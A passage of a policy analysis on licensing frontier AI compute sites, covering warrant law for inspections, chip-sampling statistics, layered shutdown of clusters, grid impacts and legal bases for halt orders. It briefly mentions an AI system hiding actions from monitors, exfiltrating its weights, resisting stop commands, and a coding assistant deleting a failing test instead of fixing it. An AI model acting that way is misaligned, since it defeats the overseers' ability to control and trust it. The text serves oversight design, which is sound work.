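A government can't satisfy the second factor just by adding an inspection clause, because the clause would then justify itself. How the law defines the industry also matters. The Tenth Circuit cited a case in which another appeals court treated charter fishing as a separate industry from commercial fishing. A licensing law should therefore define frontier compute facilities separately from ordinary data centers, which are harder to portray as dangerous.

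In the same fishing case, the court thought that requiring boats to carry trackers that sent their location to the government appeared to be a search. Power and network sensors that report to the licensing authority might also count as searches, so the law should expressly authorize them and limit what they collect.

The government would also have to show why inspectors couldn't get a warrant in advance without notifying the operator. An operator can stop a job or delete files in minutes, though it can't remove thousands of chips overnight. That justifies unannounced inspections, but inspectors can arrive unannounced with a warrant. The safest law would therefore require a warrant unless the operator consents or an emergency requires immediate entry.

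### Consent written into a license

A license could instead state that the operator agrees in advance to inspections. A warrant requires a judge's approval instead of the owner's, and the exception for closely regulated businesses makes a search lawful whether or not the owner agrees. A consent clause, however, depends on an agreement that the applicant had to give to stay in business.

Under Kansas law, anyone who accepted a kennel license had "conclusively" consented to routine inspections. The Tenth Circuit revived a challenge to this condition but did not decide whether it was valid. In June 2025, district judge Kathryn Vratil permanently barred the state from making surprise routine inspections of boarding and training kennels without a warrant, and from requiring licensees to give up Fourth Amendment rights. Kansas told Farm Journal that it was complying (*Warrantless Searches of Private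 Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*).

According to Jerry Hawkins, in *A new federal ruling may reshape how Kansas conducts inspections*, state officials can still inspect a kennel before granting its first license, after a complaint, or with a warrant. A judge might also be more willing to allow inspections of a site that trains dangerous AI models than of a dog-training kennel. Even so, a license clause requiring consent to inspections adds little if the warrant exception for closely regulated businesses applies, and it may be invalid if the exception doesn't apply.

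The license could still require the operator to provide escorts when inspectors arrive, and to preserve all records and leave the equipment as it is while the authority gets a warrant. The law also needs to specify whether inspectors may force their way in. In 1970, the Supreme Court ruled against federal agents who had broken into a locked liquor storeroom, because the statute they were enforcing set a fine for refusing entry but did not authorize force.

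Few operators would probably refuse an inspection. The Tenth Circuit cited a case about precious metal dealers in which a state's chief examiner testified that only one dealer had refused to show records in three years.

### From arrival to closing the findings

The authority can give advance notice of some checks, such as inspections of shielded walls, which an operator can't build overnight, and shutdown tests, which need the right engineers on duty. Checks on jobs, logs and access lists should be unannounced.

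Past results can determine how often inspectors return. Kansas inspects a kennel every 15 to 24 months if the kennel passed its last three inspections, but every 3 to 12 months if it failed either of the last two. The authority would need shorter intervals for compute facilities because an operator can finish a large training run in a month.

Inspectors begin by showing their credentials. The operator should verify these with a contact it already has at the authority, since a spy could pose as an inspector. Before the tour, the inspectors record the latest root hash of the operator's log and ask for a list of running jobs, so that they can detect any later change.

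Next they compare the chips with the inventory. They pick random serial numbers from the list and look for those chips in the racks, which can reveal missing chips. They also pick random chips from the racks and look them up in the list, which can reveal undeclared ones. Belfield suggests that auditors also check for tampering with built-in features such as location tracking, and that their results should match the operator's usage reports. He also describes a remote check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared job.

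The inspectors then choose some past hours at random and compare the job log with the power and network readings. Suppose the log for a 36,000-chip site shows 18,000 chips working and the rest idle, but the meter shows 45 MW. At 1.4 kW each, the working chips account for about 25 MW. The other 18,000 would have to draw about 1.1 kW each, far too much for idle chips.

Interviews can reveal things the readings don't. A technician may not know what a job was training but may remember an order to stay out of one room. The workplace safety law at issue in *Barlow's* lets inspectors question employees in private, and a compute licensing law should do the same. Inspectors should pick employees from the shift schedule instead of letting managers choose them.

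For the shutdown test, inspectors choose which racks to shut down and watch an independent power meter as the operator turns them off. The operator should save its work first so the test doesn't ruin a training run.

Before they leave, the inspectors tell the operator about anything urgent. The written report links each finding to a license condition and sets a deadline for fixing it. The operator can correct factual errors and mark trade secrets before the report becomes final. Inspectors should close a serious finding only after they have seen the repair or tested it themselves.

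### How many chips to check

If a share p of the chips is missing or altered, one random check has a chance of 1 − p of missing the problem. The chance that n checks all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of finding at least one affected chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of chips are affected, checking 299 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table applies the formula to a site with 36,000 chips.

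| Affected chips | Share | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 360 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 36 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 10,784 | 16,577 |

These figures are slightly too high because the formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. Without repeats, they would need about 9,300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips. At five minutes each, 299 checks would take about 25 hours of work, which four inspectors could do in a day. The 9,300 checks would take months of work, so shipping records would matter more in that case.

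The number of checks needed depends on the share of affected chips and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with 700,000 chips, 299 checks would reliably detect a loss of 1%, but 1% is 7,000 chips, enough to fill a 10 MW data center. Inspectors would need about 5,800 checks to have the same chance of detecting 360 missing chips. The authority should therefore decide how many missing chips would be dangerous and set the sample size accordingly.

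The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be in the sample. If inspectors always visit the two rooms nearest the entrance, an operator can remove chips from a third room without being caught. If the operator learns in advance which serial numbers will be checked, it can repair or replace those chips. Inspectors should draw the sample on site, after the operator has committed to its inventory, using a method that neither side can influence.

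Checking whole racks to save time also makes inspectors less likely to find missing chips. Suppose the site has 500 racks of 72 chips each, and the operator has emptied five of them. Checking all 360 chip positions in five random racks has only about a 5% chance of including an empty rack. Checking 299 positions picked at random from across the site has a 95% chance of including at least one from an empty rack.

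Inspectors also need more checks if their test is unreliable. If it recognizes an altered chip only half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299. An operator might also move chips between rooms so that inspectors count them twice, or borrow some from another site. Seals on the racks and simultaneous inspections would make this harder. The operator's inventory won't include chips it never declared, so the authority also needs sales records from the chip suppliers.

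### Secrets, clearances and costs

Inspectors may see a developer's unreleased models, its competitors' plans and its customers' names. An operator that expects this information to leak will resist their requests. *Certified Safe* recommends that an AI regulator have strong information and personnel security to protect competition and to keep its own access.

Inspectors should read sensitive files on the operator's premises and take away only their findings. Codes can replace customers' names until inspectors need a name to look into a discrepancy. Criminal penalties for leaks would help, as would a temporary ban on former inspectors working for a competitor. Customer files resemble the hotel registers in *Patel*, so an operator should be able to challenge a demand for them before it faces a penalty, though it would have to preserve the files in the meantime.

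An inspector with access to model weights is as much of an insider risk as an employee with the same access. The government should vet inspectors at least as strictly as the operator vets its staff, and the two-person rule should apply to inspectors too. The operator's technicians can handle the equipment while the inspectors watch. The authority should issue each inspector one clearance valid at every licensed site, because an operator that ran its own checks could delay an inspection by weeks.

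Operators could pay for all this through their license fees. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year including overheads, ten working full time at the 36,000-chip site would cost $3 million a year, about 0.2% of the site's estimated $1.6 billion construction cost. The operator should pay the authority a fixed annual fee based on the site's critical IT load, plus the cost of repeat visits after a failed inspection. Operators should not choose and pay their own inspectors, because the inspectors might then be lenient to keep the work.

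### Evaluators who come by invitation

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. This access avoids the warrant problem because the companies agree to it freely. Evaluators who are there every day may also notice what a visiting inspector would miss, such as a team that routinely ignores a security rule.

A company that admits inspectors voluntarily sets the terms of their visit. Unless a contract prevents it, the company can keep them out of a building, limit what they publish or ask them to leave. An inspector with statutory power can get a warrant if the company refuses, and the law can punish managers who lie or destroy evidence. The authority also chooses its own inspectors and can compare what they find at different companies.

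Embedded evaluators could support government inspections. In *Barlow's*, the Court noted that employees are free to report violations they see at work and that the government can use their reports. A license could protect embedded evaluators who report violations, and their reports could help the authority get a warrant. A license could also require operators to host permanent government inspectors, as some nuclear plants and large banks do. Because these inspectors would not be there at the operator's invitation, the law would have to give them a right of entry that satisfies the Fourth Amendment.

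## How a large AI cluster can be shut down or isolated quickly

A halt order is a legally binding instruction to stop some or all computing at a facility. An operator can obey one only if it has already built and tested the means to do so. The operator can stop one job while thousands of others continue, or isolate the site by cutting its network connections while the machines stay on. One of these is usually better than switching off the whole site.

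### Six steps, from mildest to most severe

There appears to be no public standard for how long each step should take. The times below are rough estimates for a site with the right equipment and trained staff on duty.

| Step | What acts | Time | Loss | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one job | Scheduling software | Seconds to 5 minutes | Work since the last save | All other jobs |
| Suspend a customer | Account and scheduling software | 5 to 15 minutes | All the customer's jobs and services | Other customers' jobs |
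| Cut outside links | Routers at the edge of the site | Seconds to 5 minutes | Service to users, remote access | All computing inside |
| Cut links between chips | Network switches inside the site | Seconds to 5 minutes | Large training runs | Jobs that fit in one rack |
| Power down in sequence | Server controllers, then breakers | 10 to 60 minutes | Little, if saving works | Cooling, logs, door locks |
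| Trip the breakers | Breakers on grid and backup power | Seconds | Unsaved work, perhaps some hardware | Anything on a separate supply |

An operator can respond to an undeclared training run by stopping that one job, if it knows which job it is. When suspending a customer, the operator must also block the customer's logins, or the customer (or an AI agent using its account) could start again.

Cutting the site's outside network links is probably the most useful step in an emergency. Within minutes, it stops an AI system at the site from attacking computers elsewhere or sending out its own weights, and the operator can easily reverse it. But a training run whose data is already on site would continue. Staff who work remotely also lose access, so the operator needs people in the building who can carry out any remaining steps.

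Large training runs stall almost at once when the operator cuts the links between chips, because the chips constantly exchange results. A finished model is harder to stop this way. Chips in the same rack often have their own direct links, so after the cut, a site with 500 racks might still be running 500 copies of a model.

### Saving a training run

To resume a training run later, the developer needs the model's weights, the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, and a record of which data the model has already seen. Together these take roughly 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Storage that can write 500 gigabytes per second would save them in 28 seconds.

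Developers already save their work regularly because chips often fail. At a site with a critical IT load of 500 MW, which can power about 357,000 chips, an instant stop 30 minutes after the last save would waste about 180,000 chip-hours. Those chip-hours would cost about $230,000 at the Institute for Progress's estimate of hardware cost, a small loss compared with the kind of harm that would justify an emergency halt.

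The operator shouldn't be able to delay a halt until a save succeeds. The license could allow two minutes for saving, after which the machines go off even if the save is unfinished. One reason for a time limit is that saving depends on software running on the machines the operator is trying to stop.

### Controls that the AI system can't reach

An operator normally manages jobs through the same network and software that run them. If an attacker or an AI system has taken over part of the cluster, the operator's commands may not work.

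Most servers contain a small separate computer, the management controller, which can switch the server off even when its main software has stopped responding. The operator should connect these controllers to a control network that has its own switches, accounts and backup power, and that the machines running customers' jobs cannot reach. The circuit breakers need the same separation. An operator that uses an AI model to help run the data center should keep that model off the control network too.

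Management controllers have had security flaws, so software should not be the only way to shut down the site. Staff should be able to open the main breakers by hand and reach the licensing authority on a phone line that doesn't depend on the site's network.

### Backup power and cooling

Disconnecting a data center from the grid does not turn it off, because its backup power is designed to take over. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, describes the usual designs in its January 2025 *Incident Review*. In one, battery units of 2 to 5 MW each supply the machines until diesel generators start. In another, each rack has its own 3 to 4 kW battery. In a third, a spinning flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

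To stop the machines, the operator must therefore also block the generators from starting and disconnect the batteries. A 500 MW site would have between 100 and 250 of the large battery units, which a control system could disconnect together. If the batteries were in the racks instead, the site would have at least 125,000 of them. Blocking the generators and letting the batteries run down may then be more practical, since the batteries are meant to last only until the generators take over.

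Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit, for use in a fire or when someone is being electrocuted. It typically cuts both the main supply and the battery supply to that room. To use these buttons to halt a whole cluster, the operator would need to link them across rooms without making it easy to switch off the whole site by accident.

The pumps and fans that cool a cluster need a separate power supply that stays on for several minutes after the chips go off. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a stopped chip needs little cooling, but chips could overheat if the pumps stopped while the chips continued on battery power. A rack of 72 chips gives off about 100 kW. If it held 50 liters of cooling water and the water stopped circulating, the water would warm by about half a degree Celsius per second, or 30 degrees in about a minute. Chips have built-in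 protection against overheating, but an operator shouldn't rely on it for thousands of racks at once.

### The Virginia event of July 2024

Grid operators must keep generation and demand balanced at every moment. If a large user suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 Hz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, equipment can disconnect to protect itself, which can spread the problem.

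At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed in an area of Virginia with many data centers. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid.

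NERC found that the data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of this load by switching to backup power. Some of these controls count voltage dips and, after three within a minute, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. That explains most of the event, since about 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and grid operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment. The event did no serious harm, but grid operators had planned for suddenly losing large power plants, not so many customers.

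A bigger event followed on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power after another line fault in Virginia (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Grid frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. More than 1,000 MW of the load switched about a minute after the rest because the first loss had pushed up the voltage. PJM, the regional grid operator, restored the balance within nine minutes.

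The second wave matters for halt orders because a sudden stop at one large site could push neighboring data centers onto backup power. An order covering a whole region would be riskier. According to figures from Dominion, the local utility, in Wharton's presentation, the maximum data center load in one Virginia county is about 4,250 MW, which is more than the load that left the grid in July 2026. The authority should therefore stagger orders to sites that share a grid, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

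### Grid standards and the Texas law

After the 2024 event, NERC began with advice. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asking grid companies to find out how each data center would behave in a disturbance and how fast its demand can rise or fall, in megawatts per minute. NERC also asked them to set up direct communication with data centers for emergencies. These actions are not mandatory. They address a serious gap in knowledge. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data center load NERC had evaluated would respond to a disturbance.

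On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to submit binding standards by the end of 2026 (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The drafts passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

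Wharton said in August that NERC's first standards would cover connection requirements and data for grid models. He expected a minimum standard for staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027. PJM's proposal also aims to keep data centers connected during such disturbances (PJM, 2026).

None of this is about halting AI systems. But a rule that a site must stay connected during a fault is compatible with a duty to switch off on command, because grid operators object to unplanned drops in demand. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in his own name, argues that the next time data centers drop gigawatts, it should be because a grid operator asked.

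Texas already makes the ability to cut a large user's power a condition of connecting to the grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law, requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting power to customers that connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025, and to install any necessary equipment before those customers connect. Utilities can use the procedure when electricity is so short that the grid operator orders forced cuts. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities.

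As supplies run out, the law also lets the grid operator direct users of about 75 MW or more that have enough backup generation either to use it or to reduce their demand. The operator can also pay users of this size to cut demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The equipment requirement is a useful precedent for a license because it shows that a government can require a means of disconnection before a site opens. But the law exists to save electricity. A data center that switches to its own generators relieves the grid and can continue training a model, so a license would have to require the computing itself to stop. The law's 24 hours' notice is also far too slow for an emergency involving AI.

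### Ramping down a 500 MW site

If the authority orders the 500 MW site to stop all computing and the operator trips every breaker, grid and backup together, the grid loses 500 MW of demand at once. Based on scaling from the 2024 and 2026 events, this would raise the frequency of the eastern US grid by only about 0.012 to 0.016 Hz. Local voltage would be a greater concern. On a smaller grid, such as Singapore's, the frequency would rise much more.

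The operator could instead reduce demand at a steady rate:

time to zero = site load ÷ ramp rate

At 50 MW per minute, the site takes 10 minutes to ramp down to zero power. Demand averages half its normal level over that time, so the chips do as much work as in five minutes at full speed. That is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization, or 0.04% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A ten-minute delay is therefore harmless if the problem is an unauthorized training run, but too long if an AI agent is attacking a hospital's computers. In that case, the operator should cut the site's outside network links first and then ramp down.

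Reducing power gradually is hard because all the chips in a large training run work in step. If the operator stops a tenth of them, the rest wait for the missing results and their power use falls too. Stopping even one job can cause a sudden drop of hundreds of megawatts if that job fills the site. To lower demand gradually, the operator can have idle chips run meaningless calculations and switch them off in groups.

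Batteries can protect the grid while allowing the chips to stop immediately. When the chips shut off, the batteries start charging at nearly 500 MW, then gradually reduce that rate. The last column of the table shows how much spare capacity the batteries would need.

| Ramp rate | Time to zero | Work done during the ramp | Battery capacity for an instant stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW per minute | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes at full speed | 21 MWh |
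| 50 MW per minute | 10 minutes | 5 minutes at full speed | 42 MWh |
| 25 MW per minute | 20 minutes | 10 minutes at full speed | 83 MWh |

Ordinary backup batteries are kept nearly full, so they couldn't absorb this much energy. The facility operator would need extra batteries that are always kept partly empty. The right ramp rate depends on the local grid, so the authority should get it from the grid operator instead of setting one national rate.

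### What the license would specify

The main requirement would be a maximum time for each step. The authority could start with five minutes each to stop a job, cut the outside links or cut the links between chips, and 15 minutes to suspend a customer. It could allow one minute to trip the breakers and 30 minutes for a full power-down in sequence, or longer if the agreed ramp rate requires it. The time would be measured from when the operator received a valid order to when independent power or network readings confirmed the result. To meet these limits, the operator would need qualified staff on site day and night.

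The license should also require the shutdown system to be independent of every AI system at the site. No hosted model should be able to send commands to it, change its settings or read its passwords. Inspectors could check this by examining the control network and asking staff to carry out each shutdown step by hand.

Dual authorization, the same two-person approval that protects model weights, would prevent one angry employee or someone with a stolen password from shutting down the site alone. It suits the two steps that cut power, because a mistake there could cost millions of dollars and disturb the grid. One duty manager should be enough to cut the outside links, because a mistake is easy to reverse and a delay could be dangerous. The emergency buttons that protect people from fire and electric shock must still work for anyone who presses them.

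### Live tests and restart

A written shutdown plan is weak evidence that a site can shut down. In Virginia, the data centers' controls worked as designed, but the result surprised grid operators. The site's operator should test the real equipment under load, starting before the site opens. NERC already recommends that grid companies test a new data center at full load and at no load, where possible, with its computing equipment running. During the same tests, the authority could measure how long the site takes to power down.

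After that, the operator could stop a test job every month, cut one hall's outside links every three months, and power down the whole site once a year. At the cost used above, an idle hour at the 500 MW site costs about $460,000. An annual test that stopped work for four hours would therefore cost about $1.8 million, or 0.01% of the roughly $16 billion needed to build the site. The operator should repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the network, power supply or backup system.

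The license needs separate rules for restarting, because servers often turn on automatically when power returns and scheduling software may resume interrupted jobs. It should require a lock that prevents a restart until authorized staff release it in person. In Virginia, controls that counted voltage dips kept data centers off the grid until someone reconnected them, so this kind of lock is ordinary engineering.

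Before a restart, the operator should preserve the logs, identify what went wrong and check that nobody has altered the machines. It can then restore power in stages and reconnect the outside links last. NERC warns that how fast large users reconnect matters as much as how fast power plants change their output. The operator should also expect some hardware to fail. If 1% of the chips at the 500 MW site did not come back on, staff would have to repair or replace about 3,600.

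### The switch as a target

A system that can stop a frontier compute facility is useful to anyone who wants to hurt its owner. A criminal could demand a ransom, and a hostile state could interrupt a rival's most important training run. An attacker who controlled the switches at many sites could also use them to attack the power grid.

Connecting the switches to a central control room at the authority would make this much worse. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely, or automatically when they exceed a computing threshold. This would not depend on the operator's cooperation, but one stolen key or software error might stop many sites at once. An automatic trigger would also need sensors with far fewer false alarms than Kimpson's.

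It would be safer for the authority to send its order to people at the site, who would confirm it through a second channel before acting. This takes a few minutes longer and fails if the operator refuses. In case of refusal, the authority could arrange for the utility to disconnect the site, though someone would still have to go in and stop the generators. Each site should have its own passwords and keys, so that a theft at one does not endanger the others.

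### Sites shared with hospitals and banks

Stopping one job or suspending one customer at a shared data center should not affect other customers. Disconnecting or powering down an entire AI cluster can affect them if they share its routers, breakers or cooling. In October 2023, a cooling failure at a shared data center in Singapore disrupted banking services.

It is best to put the AI cluster in its own hall, with separate outside links, power circuits and backup, so that the operator can trip that hall's breakers without affecting, for example, a hospital's servers at the same site. This is fairly easy in a new building but may be impractical in an old one. If the operator can't separate a frontier cluster from critical services, the license could prohibit hosting both at the same site, or require the critical customers to have a second site ready to take over.

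The operator should also keep a current list of which customers depend on each circuit and network link. Without one, the authority could not know whether an order to stop an AI model would also shut down an emergency room's records system. Texas's exemption for critical customers would not solve this, because it treats each grid customer as a whole, and the hospital's systems and the AI developer's may be behind the same meter.

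### Copies of the model elsewhere

The main limit of a local shutdown is that it does not affect copies of the model running elsewhere, and a developer that serves the public usually runs its models at several data centers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI system remains in data centers. They say it may not be technically feasible if the system has spread widely to personal computers, because finding every copy could be effectively impossible. The remedies they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

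This makes the first few minutes important. Over an uncapped link of 100 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in 80 seconds, before anyone had read the halt order. With outgoing data capped at 1 megabit per second, less than 40 megabytes could leave in the five minutes allowed for cutting the outside links. The cap protects the model until staff can cut the links, but a shutdown can do little about copies that have already left the site.

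A license could require operators to record where they send copies of the most dangerous models, and require developers to keep a current list of every site that holds a copy. The authority could then send halt orders to all the licensed sites on the list at once. It would need other governments' help with copies abroad, and it could not recall published or stolen weights.

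## Who may order a halt, and on what grounds

No US law gives the government a general power to halt computing at a data center, but in June 2026 its use of export controls led to two of the most capable AI models going offline. On June 12 it told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

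The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the examples it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. This account comes from the company that had to suspend access to its product, and the government may have had better evidence than it shared. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

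Export controls restrict who may use a model, so a training run at a US site with only American staff and no outside users could continue. A company would also have little chance to object, because the export control statute exempts most decisions from the usual court review.

### Emergency powers that already exist

Congress wrote the other emergency powers for wars, foreign threats and power shortages. Court injunctions are more flexible, but a judge can grant one only in support of a legal claim.

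| Power | Operative test | Could it stop a US data center? |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" | Only if the threat is largely foreign |
| Defense Production Act | Allocation "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Perhaps some jobs, by claiming the chips for defense work |
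| Communications Act, section 706(d) | "A state or threat of war involving the United States" | Perhaps the outside links |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | An emergency such as "a shortage of electric energy" | Probably not |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | For cyberattacks on the grid, "a malicious act using electronic communication" | Perhaps, through the utility |
| Court injunction | The plaintiff is "likely to suffer irreparable harm" and likely to win | Yes, if someone is breaking the law |

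The first of these laws lets the president declare an emergency and block the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest. That could cover a cluster rented by a Chinese company, but it would not easily cover an American company's AI agents running on its own American chips.

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to defense needs. The government could in theory use it to fill a cluster with its own computing jobs, which would push out a dangerous job. But the Act is meant to increase supply, and a court might reject an allocation whose real purpose was to shut a site down. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because no statute authorized it.

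The electricity powers have a similar limit. Section 202(c) lets the Energy Department order companies to generate and deliver power, which is nearly the opposite of cutting off a customer. Section 215A might let it order a utility to disconnect a data center whose AI agents were attacking the grid, but not one whose agents were attacking a hospital. A disconnected data center could also keep running on its backup generators.

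A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once. The victim of an AI agent's attack could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but would have to know whom to sue. That law punishes intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when the developer didn't expect the attack.

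### The order that closed Peach Bottom

If a facility were licensed, the authority could order a halt without finding that there is a war, a foreign enemy or a shortage of electricity. For example, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rule on orders, 10 CFR 2.202, an order must state the violations, hazards or other facts that justify it. The operator normally gets a few weeks to answer and demand a hearing. But the NRC can make the order effective immediately if it finds that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires" or that the violation was willful.

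The operator must then obey the order while contesting it. It can ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". To keep the order in force, the NRC needs only "adequate evidence", a standard close to the probable cause that police need for an arrest.

The NRC used an earlier version of this rule in 1987 against Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 24, the NRC received information that control room operators were sleeping on duty. On March 31, it ordered the plant's operator to shut down the one running reactor and to keep the other, already off for refueling, shut down. According to the order, staff had slept or been inattentive at times for at least five months, particularly on the night shift.

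The NRC could order the halt because nobody could rely on the people running the reactor. There had been no accident, and the NRC did not have to prove that one was about to happen. The company had to submit a plan for safe operation and get the NRC's approval before restarting, which took until April 1989 for the first reactor.

The case also shows the limits of this power. The NRC issued its order a week after receiving a tip, which was quick for a legal process but slow compared with a cyberattack. It also had inspectors stationed at the plant throughout the five months.

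A compute licensing authority could rely on a similar exception in general US law. Federal agencies must normally warn license holders and give them a chance to comply before suspending a license. They can skip these steps if the violation is willful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A licensing law should still define the grounds for a halt more precisely, because courts and operators have decades of experience with reactor hazards and almost none with dangerous computing.

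### Five possible triggers

The table lists five events that could justify a halt. The last column gives the mildest order likely to contain each problem.

| Trigger | False alarm | Missed event | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an AI system | A software bug, or a human hacker using the system's account | The system hides its actions or nobody reads the logs | Cut outside links |
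| Theft of model weights | A large but legitimate transfer | The thief copies slowly or carries out a drive | Cut outside links |
| Failed security | Testers exploit a flaw that no real attacker could reach | The operator passes an easy test | Fix by a deadline, or move the weights |
| Unlicensed workload | An approved job with unusual power use | The customer splits or disguises the job | Stop one job |
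| Refusal of entry | The operator is waiting for a warrant | Inspectors get in but see only what managers show them | Preserve records, then halt if the operator defies a warrant |

Theft justifies a halt only while copying is under way or if the thief still has access. Refusal of entry should justify one only when the operator defies a valid warrant, because an operator with a right to demand a warrant should be able to do so without losing its computing.

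Loss of control is the hardest ground to define. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down its AI system after a "covered incident". One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, so a halt on that basis would come late. The other kinds have no minimum harm and include hiding an action from a monitoring system and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the bill might cover a coding assistant that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the bug, although the secretary's order would have to be proportionate.

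People can also disagree about a system's goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the AI system in the July attack on Hugging Face "was directed to do something, and then did it". On that view, the system pursued its intended goal by unacceptable means. A license should therefore define loss of control by conduct that can be checked in logs, such as entering another company's computers without permission or continuing after a stop command.

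With fixed triggers like these, operators know in advance what would lead to a halt, and officials have a harder time punishing a company they dislike. But a list leaves gaps, and an operator can stay just short of a trigger. Official discretion covers events nobody foresaw but leaves more room for abuse and hesitation. Thierer considers a government kill switch far more likely to be misused or to cause new problems than to stop an attack.

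Nuclear licenses list safety equipment that must be working. If it fails, the operator must shut the reactor down or take other approved steps without waiting for an order. The NRC can use its general power to order a shutdown on other grounds, such as operators sleeping on duty. A compute license could likewise require the operator to isolate a cluster without waiting for an order after certain events, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside system. The authority could order a halt on other grounds if it found a serious and immediate danger and stated its evidence.

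### British proposals for an emergency shutdown

The United Kingdom has come closest to debating a power to shut down data centers themselves. In May 2026, MPs proposed one as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Labour MP Alex Sobel led the amendment, with 11 sponsors including Conservatives.

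The UK Parliament amendment *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would let the government make regulations allowing a minister to shut down a data center or an AI system that it hosts. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a relevant network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of outcomes such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

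The amendment would also require data center operators to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. But the emergency power covers only AI systems available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so it would not apply to a model still in training or internal testing, however dangerous the model was.

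ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September. The government refused, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That argument is good when the model runs in Texas, but weaker when the dangerous computing takes place in a British data center, because a shutdown would stop at least that part of it.

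On October 19, the government proposed its own amendment on AI cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how such incidents occur and prevent repeats, with details to follow in later regulations. Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, with sanctions for companies that refuse. Neither source describes an emergency shutdown power.

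### Testing the triggers on the events of 2026

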